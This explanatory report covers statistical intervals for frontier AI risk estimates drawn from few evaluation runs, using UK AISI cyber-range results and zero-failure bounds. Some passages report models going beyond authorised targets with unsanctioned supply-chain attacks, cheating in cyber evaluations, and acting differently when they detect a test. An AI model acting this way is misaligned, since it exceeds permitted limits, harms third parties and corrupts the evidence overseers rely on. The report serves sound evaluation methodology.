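# Uncertainty in estimates of frontier AI risk when evaluation data are scarce

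## What an evaluation estimates and what an interval around it says

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The company that built a model, and often a government institute, runs evaluations on it before or soon after its release. An evaluation is a set of tests that measure what the model can do or how it behaves. Each test problem or scenario is a task, and each attempt by the model at a task is a run. To assess a danger, such as the model breaking into a network or helping with a weapon, evaluators count the runs in which the model does the dangerous thing and treat the share of such runs as evidence about the risk. That share is an estimate, because a second batch of runs would give a somewhat different number, and the difference can be large when a batch has only a dozen runs. Statisticians attach an interval to the estimate to show how much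 it could vary between batches, though some of their most familiar formulas assume far more data than a frontier evaluation supplies.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range" to date, which is a simulated computer network for the model to attack. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, after an unrelated infrastructure problem ended its twelfth run early. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive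 cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It also advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The NCSC knows a good deal about British networks from other sources, but the new evidence consisted of 23 successful runs against one simulated network.

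In this report, a *failure* is a run in which the model shows the dangerous behaviour or capability that evaluators are testing for. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, so it failed 12 times out of 12. The *failure rate* is the share of runs that would be failures if evaluators repeated the test indefinitely.

### Why the numbers stay small

The runs on Zero Energy were affordable. Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so a dozen runs of the newer model cost about $2,000. But the network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), so the evidence consists of many runs on one task instead of one run on each of many tasks.

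Longer tasks are expensive to run. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI studied 289 software and cyber tasks and found that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. At the price of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs, a billion tokens costs roughly $2,300. Quick release cycles also leave evaluators less time for each model, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*.

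Expert-written problems are costly in a different way. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), whose title refers to the central limit theorem behind the usual formula for error bars, gives several examples. A test of contract reading with 510 labelled documents cost an estimated $2 million. FrontierMath, which more than 60 mathematicians helped to write, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three. Evaluators can sometimes use fewer problems. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how researchers cut a 14,000-question benchmark to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. But that method requires a large benchmark to select from, and nobody has thousands of tasks like Zero Energy.

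Tests that need people are even smaller. In 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* noted that expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, usually covers each scenario only once. Uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's success at a harmful task over the tools they already have, took too long to run for every area of concern.

### Three rates behind one score

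An *estimand* is the exact quantity someone wants to estimate. People can read "12 out of 12" as an estimate of at least three quantities, which they easily confuse.

The narrowest quantity is the **rate on these tasks**, which is how often GPT-6.2 Astra would break Zero Energy, as AISI configured it, if AISI repeated the run indefinitely. The 12 runs are direct evidence about this rate.

The **rate on tasks like these** concerns other hardened networks that AISI could have built but did not. A model can do well on one network and badly on another, and GPT-6 Astra's results differed sharply between two apparently similar sets of tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra carried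 out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's 0% was therefore a poor guide to Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulations. On 9 September, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

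The last quantity is the **rate in deployment**, which is how often the model would succeed against real organisations in the hands of real users. This is the rate that the public and most officials care about. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off and, for technical reasons, turned off one of Windows' own defences. The range was small and had automated endpoint protection, but it had no security team watching it, no cloud services and no real users. All of these differences from deployment, except the small size, plausibly made the attack easier. Other differences could make the rate in deployment higher than the measured one. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post, and thinks that better tooling, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve the results. The simulated network may also be more secure than many live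 ones, as the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, remarks in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Haigh distinguishes carefully between the estimands. He warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, but he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK enterprise networks on their own. The second statement is about deployment. Twelve runs alone could not support it, and he also draws on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters.

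### From prior to posterior

Let θ be the failure rate on these tasks. Suppose that each run has probability θ of being a failure, independently of the other runs, and that evaluators see k failures in n runs.

The *likelihood* is the probability of getting k failures in n runs, considered as a function of the failure rate θ. It is proportional to θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k), which is θ^12 for 12 failures in 12 runs. A failure rate of 90% would produce 12 failures in 12 runs about 28% of the time, a rate of 70% about 1.4% of the time, and a rate of 50% about 0.02% of the time.

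These are probabilities of the data given a rate. To get a probability for the rate given the data, a Bayesian analysis needs a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of θ was before the data came in. The convenient choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), where the positive numbers a and b set its shape. Beta(1, 1) is flat, making every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. Beta(1, 9) gives more weight to low rates and has a mean of 10%.

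Multiplying prior by likelihood gives the *posterior*, the distribution for θ after the data, up to a constant. Since both factors are powers of θ and 1−θ, the exponents add, and the product is another beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) prior, with k failures in n runs → Beta(a+k, b+n−k) posterior.

To update a Beta(a, b) prior after k failures in n runs, the evaluator adds the number of failures to a and the number of other runs to b. The posterior mean is then (a+k)/(a+b+n). The prior carries as much weight as a+b earlier runs, so the flat prior, where a and b are both 1, carries as much weight as two.

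For GPT-6.2 Astra, a flat prior and 12 failures in 12 runs give Beta(13, 1), which has a mean of 13/14, or 93%. Under this distribution, the probability that θ lies below x is x^13. The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so its lower limit satisfies x^13 = 0.025, which gives x = 0.753, and its upper limit satisfies x^13 = 0.975, which gives x = 0.998. The interval therefore runs from 75% to 99.8%.

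For GPT-6 Astra, a single run could have moved the lower end of the interval by nearly ten points. Eleven failures in 11 runs give a Beta(12, 1) posterior and an interval from 74% to 99.8%. If the lost twelfth run had finished without a break-in, the posterior would have been Beta(12, 2) and the interval 64% to 98%.

The same rule applies to the rate on tasks like these. Even if we assume that Zero Energy was a random draw from all hardened networks of its kind, and that the 12 runs proved GPT-6.2 Astra can break it, the evidence on the share of such networks the model can break is one network out of one. The posterior is Beta(2, 1), and the interval runs from 16% to 99%, which another thousand runs on Zero Energy would not narrow.

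### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

The range from 75% to 99.8% is a *credible interval*. Given the flat prior and the assumption of independent runs, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate lies inside it.

A *confidence interval* needs no prior. One standard method excludes every failure rate under which a result at least as extreme as the observed one would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If the true rate were 73.5%, 12 failures out of 12 would occur 2.5% of the time (0.735^12 = 0.025), and at lower rates they would occur less often. The method therefore excludes rates below 73.5%, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 73.5% to 100%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval this way each time, at least 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. It is not the probability that this particular interval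 contains the true rate.

People commonly read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals, as Bowyer and colleagues note, and it is easy to see why. Both carry the label "95%", the numbers here nearly coincide, and a decision-maker wants to know the probability that this model's rate is in this range, which only the credible interval supplies. With a flat prior the mistake does little harm. But take an evaluator who had good reason to start from Beta(1, 9). After the same 12 runs that evaluator holds Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 59%, and gives the range from 73.5% to 100% a probability of about 8%. The confidence interval has not changed, and reading it as "95% probable" would now be badly wrong by the evaluator's own lights. (Whether Beta(1, 9) was a sensible prior is a separate matter, and 12 failures out of 12 should make its owner wonder.)

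*Coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which an interval procedure contains the true value. Statisticians check it by simulation because a real model's true rate is unknown. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random and, for each one, generated 200 artificial data sets at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. They then computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. They also tested Bayesian credible intervals this way, although these don't guarantee any particular coverage over repeated studies at a fixed true rate.

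The *width* of an interval is the distance between its two ends. An interval from 0 to 100% has perfect coverage but is useless, and a very narrow one may miss the true value half the time, so comparing widths is fair only between methods with similar coverage. Adding runs narrows the interval, but for a failure rate near the middle of the scale, halving the width takes about four times as many runs.

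### Errors that more runs leave in place

Both kinds of interval, as computed here, cover only *sampling error*, the gap between the observed share and the true rate that comes from seeing a limited number of runs. Other errors stay the same size however many runs are added. One such error affected Zero Energy, where a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine. Every run began with that access, so 1,200 runs would have given a very precise failure rate for the misconfigured network, but not for the one AISI had intended.

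Four sources of such error come up again and again:

- The tasks may be unrepresentative of the situations that matter.
- The judge, the person or AI model that decides whether a run counts as a failure, may decide wrongly. Cheating makes this harder, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.
- Elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best, may be weak. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability.
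- The model may behave differently when it can tell that it is in a test. OpenAI lists such evaluation awareness among the findings that readers should weigh against Astra's clean results.

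## Computing an interval for one failure rate from a few dozen runs

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how it fared on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it at all. A month later AISI had results for a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

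A run counts as a failure here if the checkpoint finishes the attack, because that is the dangerous behaviour. The first checkpoint had 3 failures in 10 runs and the newer one had 6 in 10. Several formulas turn such a count into an interval for the failure rate, and with ten runs their results differ enough to matter. Each interval applies only to how often a checkpoint would finish The Last Ones, a test range whose network has no active defenders, on a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

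### The Wald interval and the bootstrap

For k failures in n runs, let p = k/n be the observed share. The textbook 95% interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

The square root is the *standard error*, an estimate of how far the observed share typically lands from the true rate. The 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. By the central limit theorem, the share in a large batch roughly follows this distribution. For 3 of 10, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/10) = 0.145, and the interval is 0.30 ± 0.28, or about 2% to 58%.

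That interval is too low. If the true rate were 2%, fewer than one in a thousand batches of ten runs would have three or more failures, so 2% hardly belongs in the interval. The Wald interval also excludes 60%, even though a true rate of 60% would produce three or fewer failures in more than 5% of batches. This happens because the formula computes the standard error from the observed share, as if that were the true rate, and uses the same standard error at both ends.

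The Wald formula fails when the observed failure rate is at or near 0% or 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in 12 of 12 runs, so p = 1, p(1−p) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that twelve runs leave no uncertainty. The interval also has zero width when no run is a failure. When the rate is close to 0% or 100%, the interval can extend past that limit. For example, 1 failure in 10 runs gives −9% to 29%. With z = 1.96, the lower limit is negative whenever p is above zero but below z²/(n+z²), which is 28% for ten runs, so this happens with one or two failures. Bowyer and colleagues found both defects in real results from a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15.

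The *bootstrap* replaces the formula with resampling. A computer draws n results at random from the n observed ones, putting each back after drawing it, so some runs appear twice and others not at all. It records the share of failures, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the shares. For 3 failures in 10 runs, the interval is 0% to 60%. The lower limit is impossible, since a model with a failure rate of zero could not have finished the attack three times. The limit is zero because 2.8% of the resamples (0.7^10) contain no failure, just over the 2.5% that the method cuts off at the lower end. When all the runs have the same result, every resample does too, and the interval again has no width.

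### Intervals that work with ten runs

Edwin Wilson published a repair in 1927. His interval contains every rate θ that satisfies

|p − θ| ≤ z × √(θ(1−θ)/n), with z = 1.96

The standard error now depends on the candidate rate θ, so it shrinks or grows as θ moves along the scale. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in θ, and its two solutions are the limits:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

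For 3 failures in 10 runs, this gives 11% to 60%, with a midpoint of 36% instead of 30%. Agresti and Coull (1998) point out in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* that the midpoint is a weighted average of the observed share and 50%, with the 50% counting as z² ≈ 4 extra runs. They simplified this for hand calculation by adding two failures and two runs without failure to the data, then applying the Wald formula. With 5 failures in 14 runs, the result is 11% to 61%.

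The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, makes no normal approximation. It is the method that gave 73.5% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have a probability of exactly 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. Both limits are points on beta distributions:

lower = 2.5% point of Beta(k, n−k+1), upper = 97.5% point of Beta(k+1, n−k)

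If k is 0, the lower limit is 0, and if k equals n, the upper limit is 100%. For 3 failures in 10 runs, the interval is 7% to 65%. This interval is wider, but its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, provided the runs are independent.

The Bayesian interval runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of the posterior. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(k+1, n−k+1). For 3 failures in 10 runs that is Beta(4, 8), and the interval is 11% to 61%. The main alternative when little is known about the rate beforehand is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½). It carries the weight of one earlier run, instead of the uniform prior's two, and gives relatively more probability to rates near 0 and 100%. Its posterior is Beta(k+½, n−k+½). Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, tabulate the Jeffreys limits for up to 30 runs, giving 9% to 61% for 3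 of 10, and show that the interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson one. They set the upper limit to 100% when every run is a failure and the lower limit to 0 when none is. A spreadsheet's inverse beta function gives all of these limits.

| 95% interval | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 2% to 58% | 30% to 90% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 60% | 30% to 90% | 100% to 100% |
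| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% | 76% to 100% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 11% to 61% | 31% to 83% | 75% to 99.8% |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 9% to 61% | 30% to 85% | 81% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% | 74% to 100% |

For 3 of 10, the intervals from the last four methods differ by at most about five percentage points at either end, and each is at least 50 points wide. The choice among these methods therefore matters less than having only ten runs. A yes-or-no count also discards information. The first checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, so many of its seven unfinished runs must have got a long way, but none of these intervals reflects that partial progress.

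### Is the newer checkpoint better?

The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap between 31% and about 60%, but overlap is a poor test of whether the two failure rates differ. Testing that requires an interval for the difference between the rates.

With uniform priors, the posterior distribution is Beta(7, 5) for the newer checkpoint's rate and Beta(4, 8) for the older one's. A computer draws one rate from each, subtracts the older checkpoint's rate from the newer one's, and repeats this many thousands of times. The average difference is 25 percentage points, and the middle 95% of the differences run from −13 to +60 points. The newer checkpoint has the higher rate in 90% of the draws, so the probability that it is better is about 0.9, given these priors and independent runs.

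The interval includes zero because a 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the draws at each end, so it would exclude zero only if at least 97.5% of them fell on one side of zero. The remaining doubt is reasonable. If both checkpoints had a true rate of 45%, the newer one would score six or more out of ten in 26% of batches, and the older one would score three or fewer in 27%. Both would happen together about 7% of the time.

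Three times as many runs would be enough to detect a difference if the shares stayed the same. At 18 of 30 against 9 of 30, the interval for the difference would run from about 4 to 50 percentage points, which excludes zero, although the two separate intervals would still overlap between 42% and 48%.

The figure of 0.9 depends on the priors. Fisher's exact test, the main frequentist method for small tables of counts, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.18 here, meaning that if the two rates were equal, nine failures would split at least this favourably to the newer checkpoint 18% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues cite Patricia Altham's 1969 result that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extremely conservative priors. Those priors would start the older checkpoint near 100% and the newer one near 0, and the probability that the newer is better would drop from 0.90 to 0.82. Separate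 uniform priors are not obviously right either, since two checkpoints of one model probably have similar rates, which would pull the difference towards zero.

Evidence from outside the calculation points the other way. The newer checkpoint also solved AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, but the earlier one had failed to complete it. That result bears on whether the newer checkpoint is the better attacker in general, whereas the 0.9 applies only to The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 3 of 10 on The Last Ones, as the earlier checkpoint did, so comparing it with the newer checkpoint uses the same numbers.

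### The evidence from simulated evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues compared most of these methods on 80,000 simulated data sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Wald intervals contained the true rate less often than their stated level at every size. Even with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their stated level, and other methods achieved the same coverage as Wald and bootstrap intervals with less width. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to their stated level even with a handful of questions, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

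Agresti and Coull had calculated the same averages exactly 27 years earlier, so the Wald result is not peculiar to one simulation. When every true rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, nominal 95% Wald intervals contain the true rate 64% of the time with 5 runs, 87.5% with 30 and 92.2% with 100. Wilson coverage stays between 95.1% and 95.5% throughout, and Clopper-Pearson coverage falls from 99.0% with 5 runs to 96.5% with 100.

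Bowyer and colleagues also checked intervals for the difference between two independent models' rates, drawing both true rates uniformly. Wald intervals again contained the true difference far too rarely when the data sets were small. Replacing the 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, a common small-sample correction, improved the coverage but gave intervals more than 100 percentage points wide at the smallest sizes. Bayesian intervals for the difference did well at all four sizes. Fisher's test gives intervals for the *odds ratio*, which divides one model's odds of failure by the other's instead of subtracting their rates. These intervals were too conservative, and with ten questions, 17% of them were infinitely wide.

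Two models often take the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. For these paired results, the team used a Bayesian model that estimates the correlation between the two models' answers, and it outperformed the non-Bayesian methods on small data sets. Pairing matters more for question sets than for The Last Ones, where each checkpoint made ten separate attempts at one task. The Bayesian approach may also suit only small data sets. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports that a Bayesian paired method for small yes-or-no evaluations deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

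The Bayesian intervals were guaranteed to score well in the main simulation, because it drew the true rates from a uniform distribution and the method assumed a uniform prior. When the true rates come from the prior, each interval has a correct 95% posterior probability of containing the rate, whatever the batch of data, so coverage averaged over all batches must also be 95%. The same would hold for any prior that matched the source of the rates. The Wald interval's failure and the Wilson interval's success were not guaranteed in this way, since neither method uses a prior.

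Bowyer and colleagues anticipated the objection and reran the simulation with true rates clustered around 50%, 83% or 17%, keeping the uniform prior for the analysis. The Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide on small data sets, which is safer than too narrow, and the problem shrank quickly as the data grew. They also fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% and 95%, generated 3,000 data sets for each, and found much the same pattern. They concluded that the coverage of Bayesian intervals is generally no worse than that of Wald intervals and often better.

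This answers the charge that the comparison was rigged, but only for rates that are not very small. All the methods treat failures and other runs symmetrically, so the results for a fixed rate of 95% also apply to a rate of 5%, the lowest the published set covers. Many of the failures that evaluators worry about are probably rarer than that.

### Coverage at one small rate

An evaluator can calculate an interval's coverage at a fixed failure rate without simulation. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the evaluator makes 30 runs. Zero failures will occur in 54.5% of such batches, one in 33.4%, two in 9.9% and three in 1.9%. The coverage is the sum of the probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contain 2%.

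| Coverage of nominal 95% intervals, 30 runs | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, bootstrap | 26% | 45% | 78% |
| Wilson | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 96% | 88% | 94% |
| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99.7% | 98% | 98% |

At failure rates of 1% or 2%, the Wald interval is close to useless, because the most likely result is no failures, and the interval is then the single point zero. The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior has below-average coverage when the true rate is 2%, because after two failures in 30 runs it starts at 2.04% and just misses the true rate. The Wald interval mostly misses by giving a rate of zero for a model that does fail, while the Bayesian interval mostly misses by slightly overstating the failure rate. For a safety decision, the first mistake is usually much worse.

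Wilson's interval can cover the true rate less often than it should when that rate is near zero. With ten runs and a true rate of about 1.8%, Agresti and Coull found that its coverage drops to 83.5%. One failure in ten gives a lower limit of about 1.8%, so if the true rate is just below that, the interval contains it only when there are no failures, which happens 83.5% of the time. More runs move the dip closer to zero but don't remove it; with 100 runs it is almost as deep and occurs at a true rate of 0.2%. The dip is easy to overlook. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives 89% as the lowest coverage for Wilson's interval, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%, but coverage drops further at some rates closer to 0% or 100%. The "add two and two" interval avoids this dip and covers the true rate at least 91.7% of the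 time with ten or more runs, although it is somewhat wider.

The Wald interval remains unreliable when failures are rare, even with many runs. In an example from Brown and colleagues with a true failure rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 runs but 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops because a batch with exactly one failure gives an upper limit just above 0.5% at 591 runs and just below it at 592. About 15% of batches contain exactly one failure, and at 592 runs all their intervals miss the true rate. The expected number of failures matters more than the number of runs, but textbook rules based on it are weak safeguards. One common rule allows the Wald interval when an evaluator expects at least five failures and at least five runs without a failure, but coverage can still fall to 87.5% or lower, however large the sample.

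### Which interval to use

Statisticians disagree about whether a 95% interval should have at least 95% coverage at every possible failure rate or only about 95% on average. Agresti and Coull think most users care about average performance over many problems, and would accept coverage that sometimes dips below 95% in return for shorter intervals. In a comment printed with the paper by Brown and colleagues, George Casella objects that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta, in another comment, prefer too much coverage to too little, and show that guaranteeing at least 95% need not make the interval much wider. A refinement of Clopper-Pearson by Blyth, Still and Casella keeps coverage at 95% or above for every rate, and with 25 runs it is at most about 2.5 percentage points wider on average than the Jeffreys interval.

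The case for judging an interval by its average coverage is weaker than usual in AI evaluations, because the average includes all failure rates from 0 to 100%. A team that tests well-behaved models for rare failures mostly encounters low failure rates, so coverage at those rates is more relevant. Guaranteed coverage matters most when someone will act on the limit itself, for instance when a developer has promised not to release a model unless the upper limit is below some threshold. If the interval only has to convey how uncertain a result is, a few percentage points of coverage make little difference.

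Arawjo is stricter about sample size. His software for analysing AI evaluations reports no statistics below 15 observations, and he warns against bootstrap intervals below 100, which agrees with everything above. The 15-observation minimum is a sensible default for software that also runs significance tests, but it would leave AISI's ten runs with no interval. Reporting 30% with an interval from 7% to 65% is more honest than reporting 30% alone. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson's interval for AI agents that operate a computer, even with only three runs per configuration.

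For one failure rate and independent runs, the Wilson interval is a good default, and a spreadsheet can compute it. Evaluators who want a probability should use the beta posterior and state the prior. With a uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate on The Last Ones is above 50% is 11% for the first checkpoint and 73% for the newer one. Clopper-Pearson or its refinement is the better choice when a decision depends on one limit of the interval and understating the danger would be a serious mistake. For 3 failures in 10 runs, it raises the upper limit from 60% to at most 65%. Results with no failures, or with runs spread over related tasks, need further care. The Wald interval and the bootstrap are best kept for samples of at least several hundred runs that include many failures and many non-failures, and even then the alternatives are just as easy to compute. To compare two models,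 evaluators should report the posterior interval for the difference and the probability that one is better. For the two checkpoints, the interval is −13 to +60 points and the probability is 0.9.

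## Interpreting a test in which no failure was seen

A safety evaluation can end without a failure, as OpenAI's did when GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target. The observed failure rate is 0%, but the true rate may well be higher. A model that fails on average once in a thousand runs has about a 90% chance of completing a hundred runs without failing. The evaluator therefore needs to know how high the failure rate could still be after n runs without a failure.

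### The rule of three

If the failure rate is θ and the runs are independent, the probability that all n runs are clean is (1−θ)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1−θ)^n = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 30 runs produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. At any higher rate, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has a higher upper limit, 11.6%, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, even though the lower limit is zero after a clean test and so can't be too high.

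The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small θ the logarithm of 1−θ is close to −θ, so the bound is roughly 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for operations done on more than 30 patients without an adverse event, and credited the formula to Hanley.

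| Clean runs | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 2,995,731 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

The last row gives a bound of one in a million, which requires about three million runs without a failure. A GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy typically cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, so three million runs would cost about $500 million and take more than 5,000 years if they ran one after another.

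### Why the prior keeps its influence

A Bayesian evaluator who starts from a Beta(a, b) prior on the failure rate and sees n clean runs has a Beta(a, b+n) posterior. Its mean is a/(a+b+n), which is close to a/n once n is much larger than a+b. If one analyst uses a = 1 (the uniform prior has a = b = 1) and another uses a = 0.1, their estimates are about 1% and 0.1% after 100 clean runs, and about 0.001% and 0.0001% after 100,000. The first estimate is still about ten times the second, and more clean runs won't bring them closer in relative terms.

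The 95% upper bounds behave the same way. For large n, they are about 3.0/n with a = 1, 1.9/n with a = 0.5 (the Jeffreys prior) and 0.6/n with a = 0.1. The rule of three gives nearly the same bound as a uniform prior, which is only one of many possible priors.

Failures would settle the disagreement quickly. After k failures the posterior mean is about (a+k)/n, so the priors with a = 1 and a = 0.1 give 2/n and 1.1/n after one failure, and 11/n and 10.1/n after ten. A clean test has no such effect because it barely distinguishes between low rates. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 1,000 runs without a failure 90% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in a million does so 99.9% of the time. A clean test therefore raises the odds of the lower rate relative to the higher one by a factor of only 1.1. Rates well above 1/n become very unlikely, but below that the posterior has nearly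 the same shape as the prior.

The value of a has a large effect on how much prior probability goes to very low failure rates. With b = 1, the prior probability that the failure rate is below x is x^a. An analyst who sets a = 0.1 therefore assumes, before any testing, a 25% chance that the model fails less than once in a million runs. With a = 0.5 the chance is 0.1%, and with a = 1 it is one in a million. The analyst may have good grounds for the 25%, but they must come from evidence other than the clean runs.

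*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice when a test shows no failures. It recommends using all the available information to form the prior, and it criticizes cautious upper bounds because they can backfire in later calculations. Suppose an old model had no failures in 10,000 runs and a new one had none in 300. The upper bounds on their failure rates are 0.03% and 1%. A cost comparison that uses these bounds would treat the new model as 33 times as dangerous, although the whole difference comes from the number of runs.

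### Predicting the runs to come

A decision-maker may care less about the failure rate than about whether the model will fail during the next N runs. The probability that all N are clean is the average of (1−θ)^N over the posterior. For a beta posterior after n clean runs, this is approximately

(n/(n+N))^a

With a = 1 and N = n, the probability of at least one failure in the next n runs after n clean runs is one half, whether n is 1,000 or a million.

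| After 1,000 clean runs, with b = 1 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 95% upper bound | 0.30% | 0.19% | 0.06% |
| Chance of a failure in the next 1,000 runs | 50% | 29% | 7% |
| Chance of a failure in the next million runs | 99.9% | 97% | 50% |

The bottom row matters most for a widely used model, since its users can easily make a million requests. The most optimistic of these analysts still gives an even chance of at least one failure over that many requests, assuming they resemble those in the test.

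### The older debate about software

Engineers faced this problem long before frontier AI, when computers began to control aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. Some of these systems had to meet extreme requirements, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours in civil aviation.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, calculates how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such software runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails, so a tester would wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

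They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would alone take about 340,000 years. Each further gain takes longer because the remaining bugs cause failures less often. A developer who retrains a model after every failure that red teamers find can expect the same difficulty, and the earlier version's failure-free runs are only indirect evidence about the retrained one.

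Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try one in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect a failure. The number of inputs a system receives matters more than its time in service, so a test with no failures is more informative about a model that a few specialists will use than about one with millions of users.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. They asked for the probability that a program will run for a further time t after running for t₀ without failure:

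((b+t₀)/(b+t₀+t))^a

This is the same formula as the one for further clean runs, except that it uses hours instead of runs and keeps b. After t₀ hours without a failure, an observer with no useful prior knowledge, represented by a = 1 and b = 0, has an even chance of seeing a failure within another t₀ hours. To have an even chance of a further billion hours without a failure, that observer must first see a billion hours without one.

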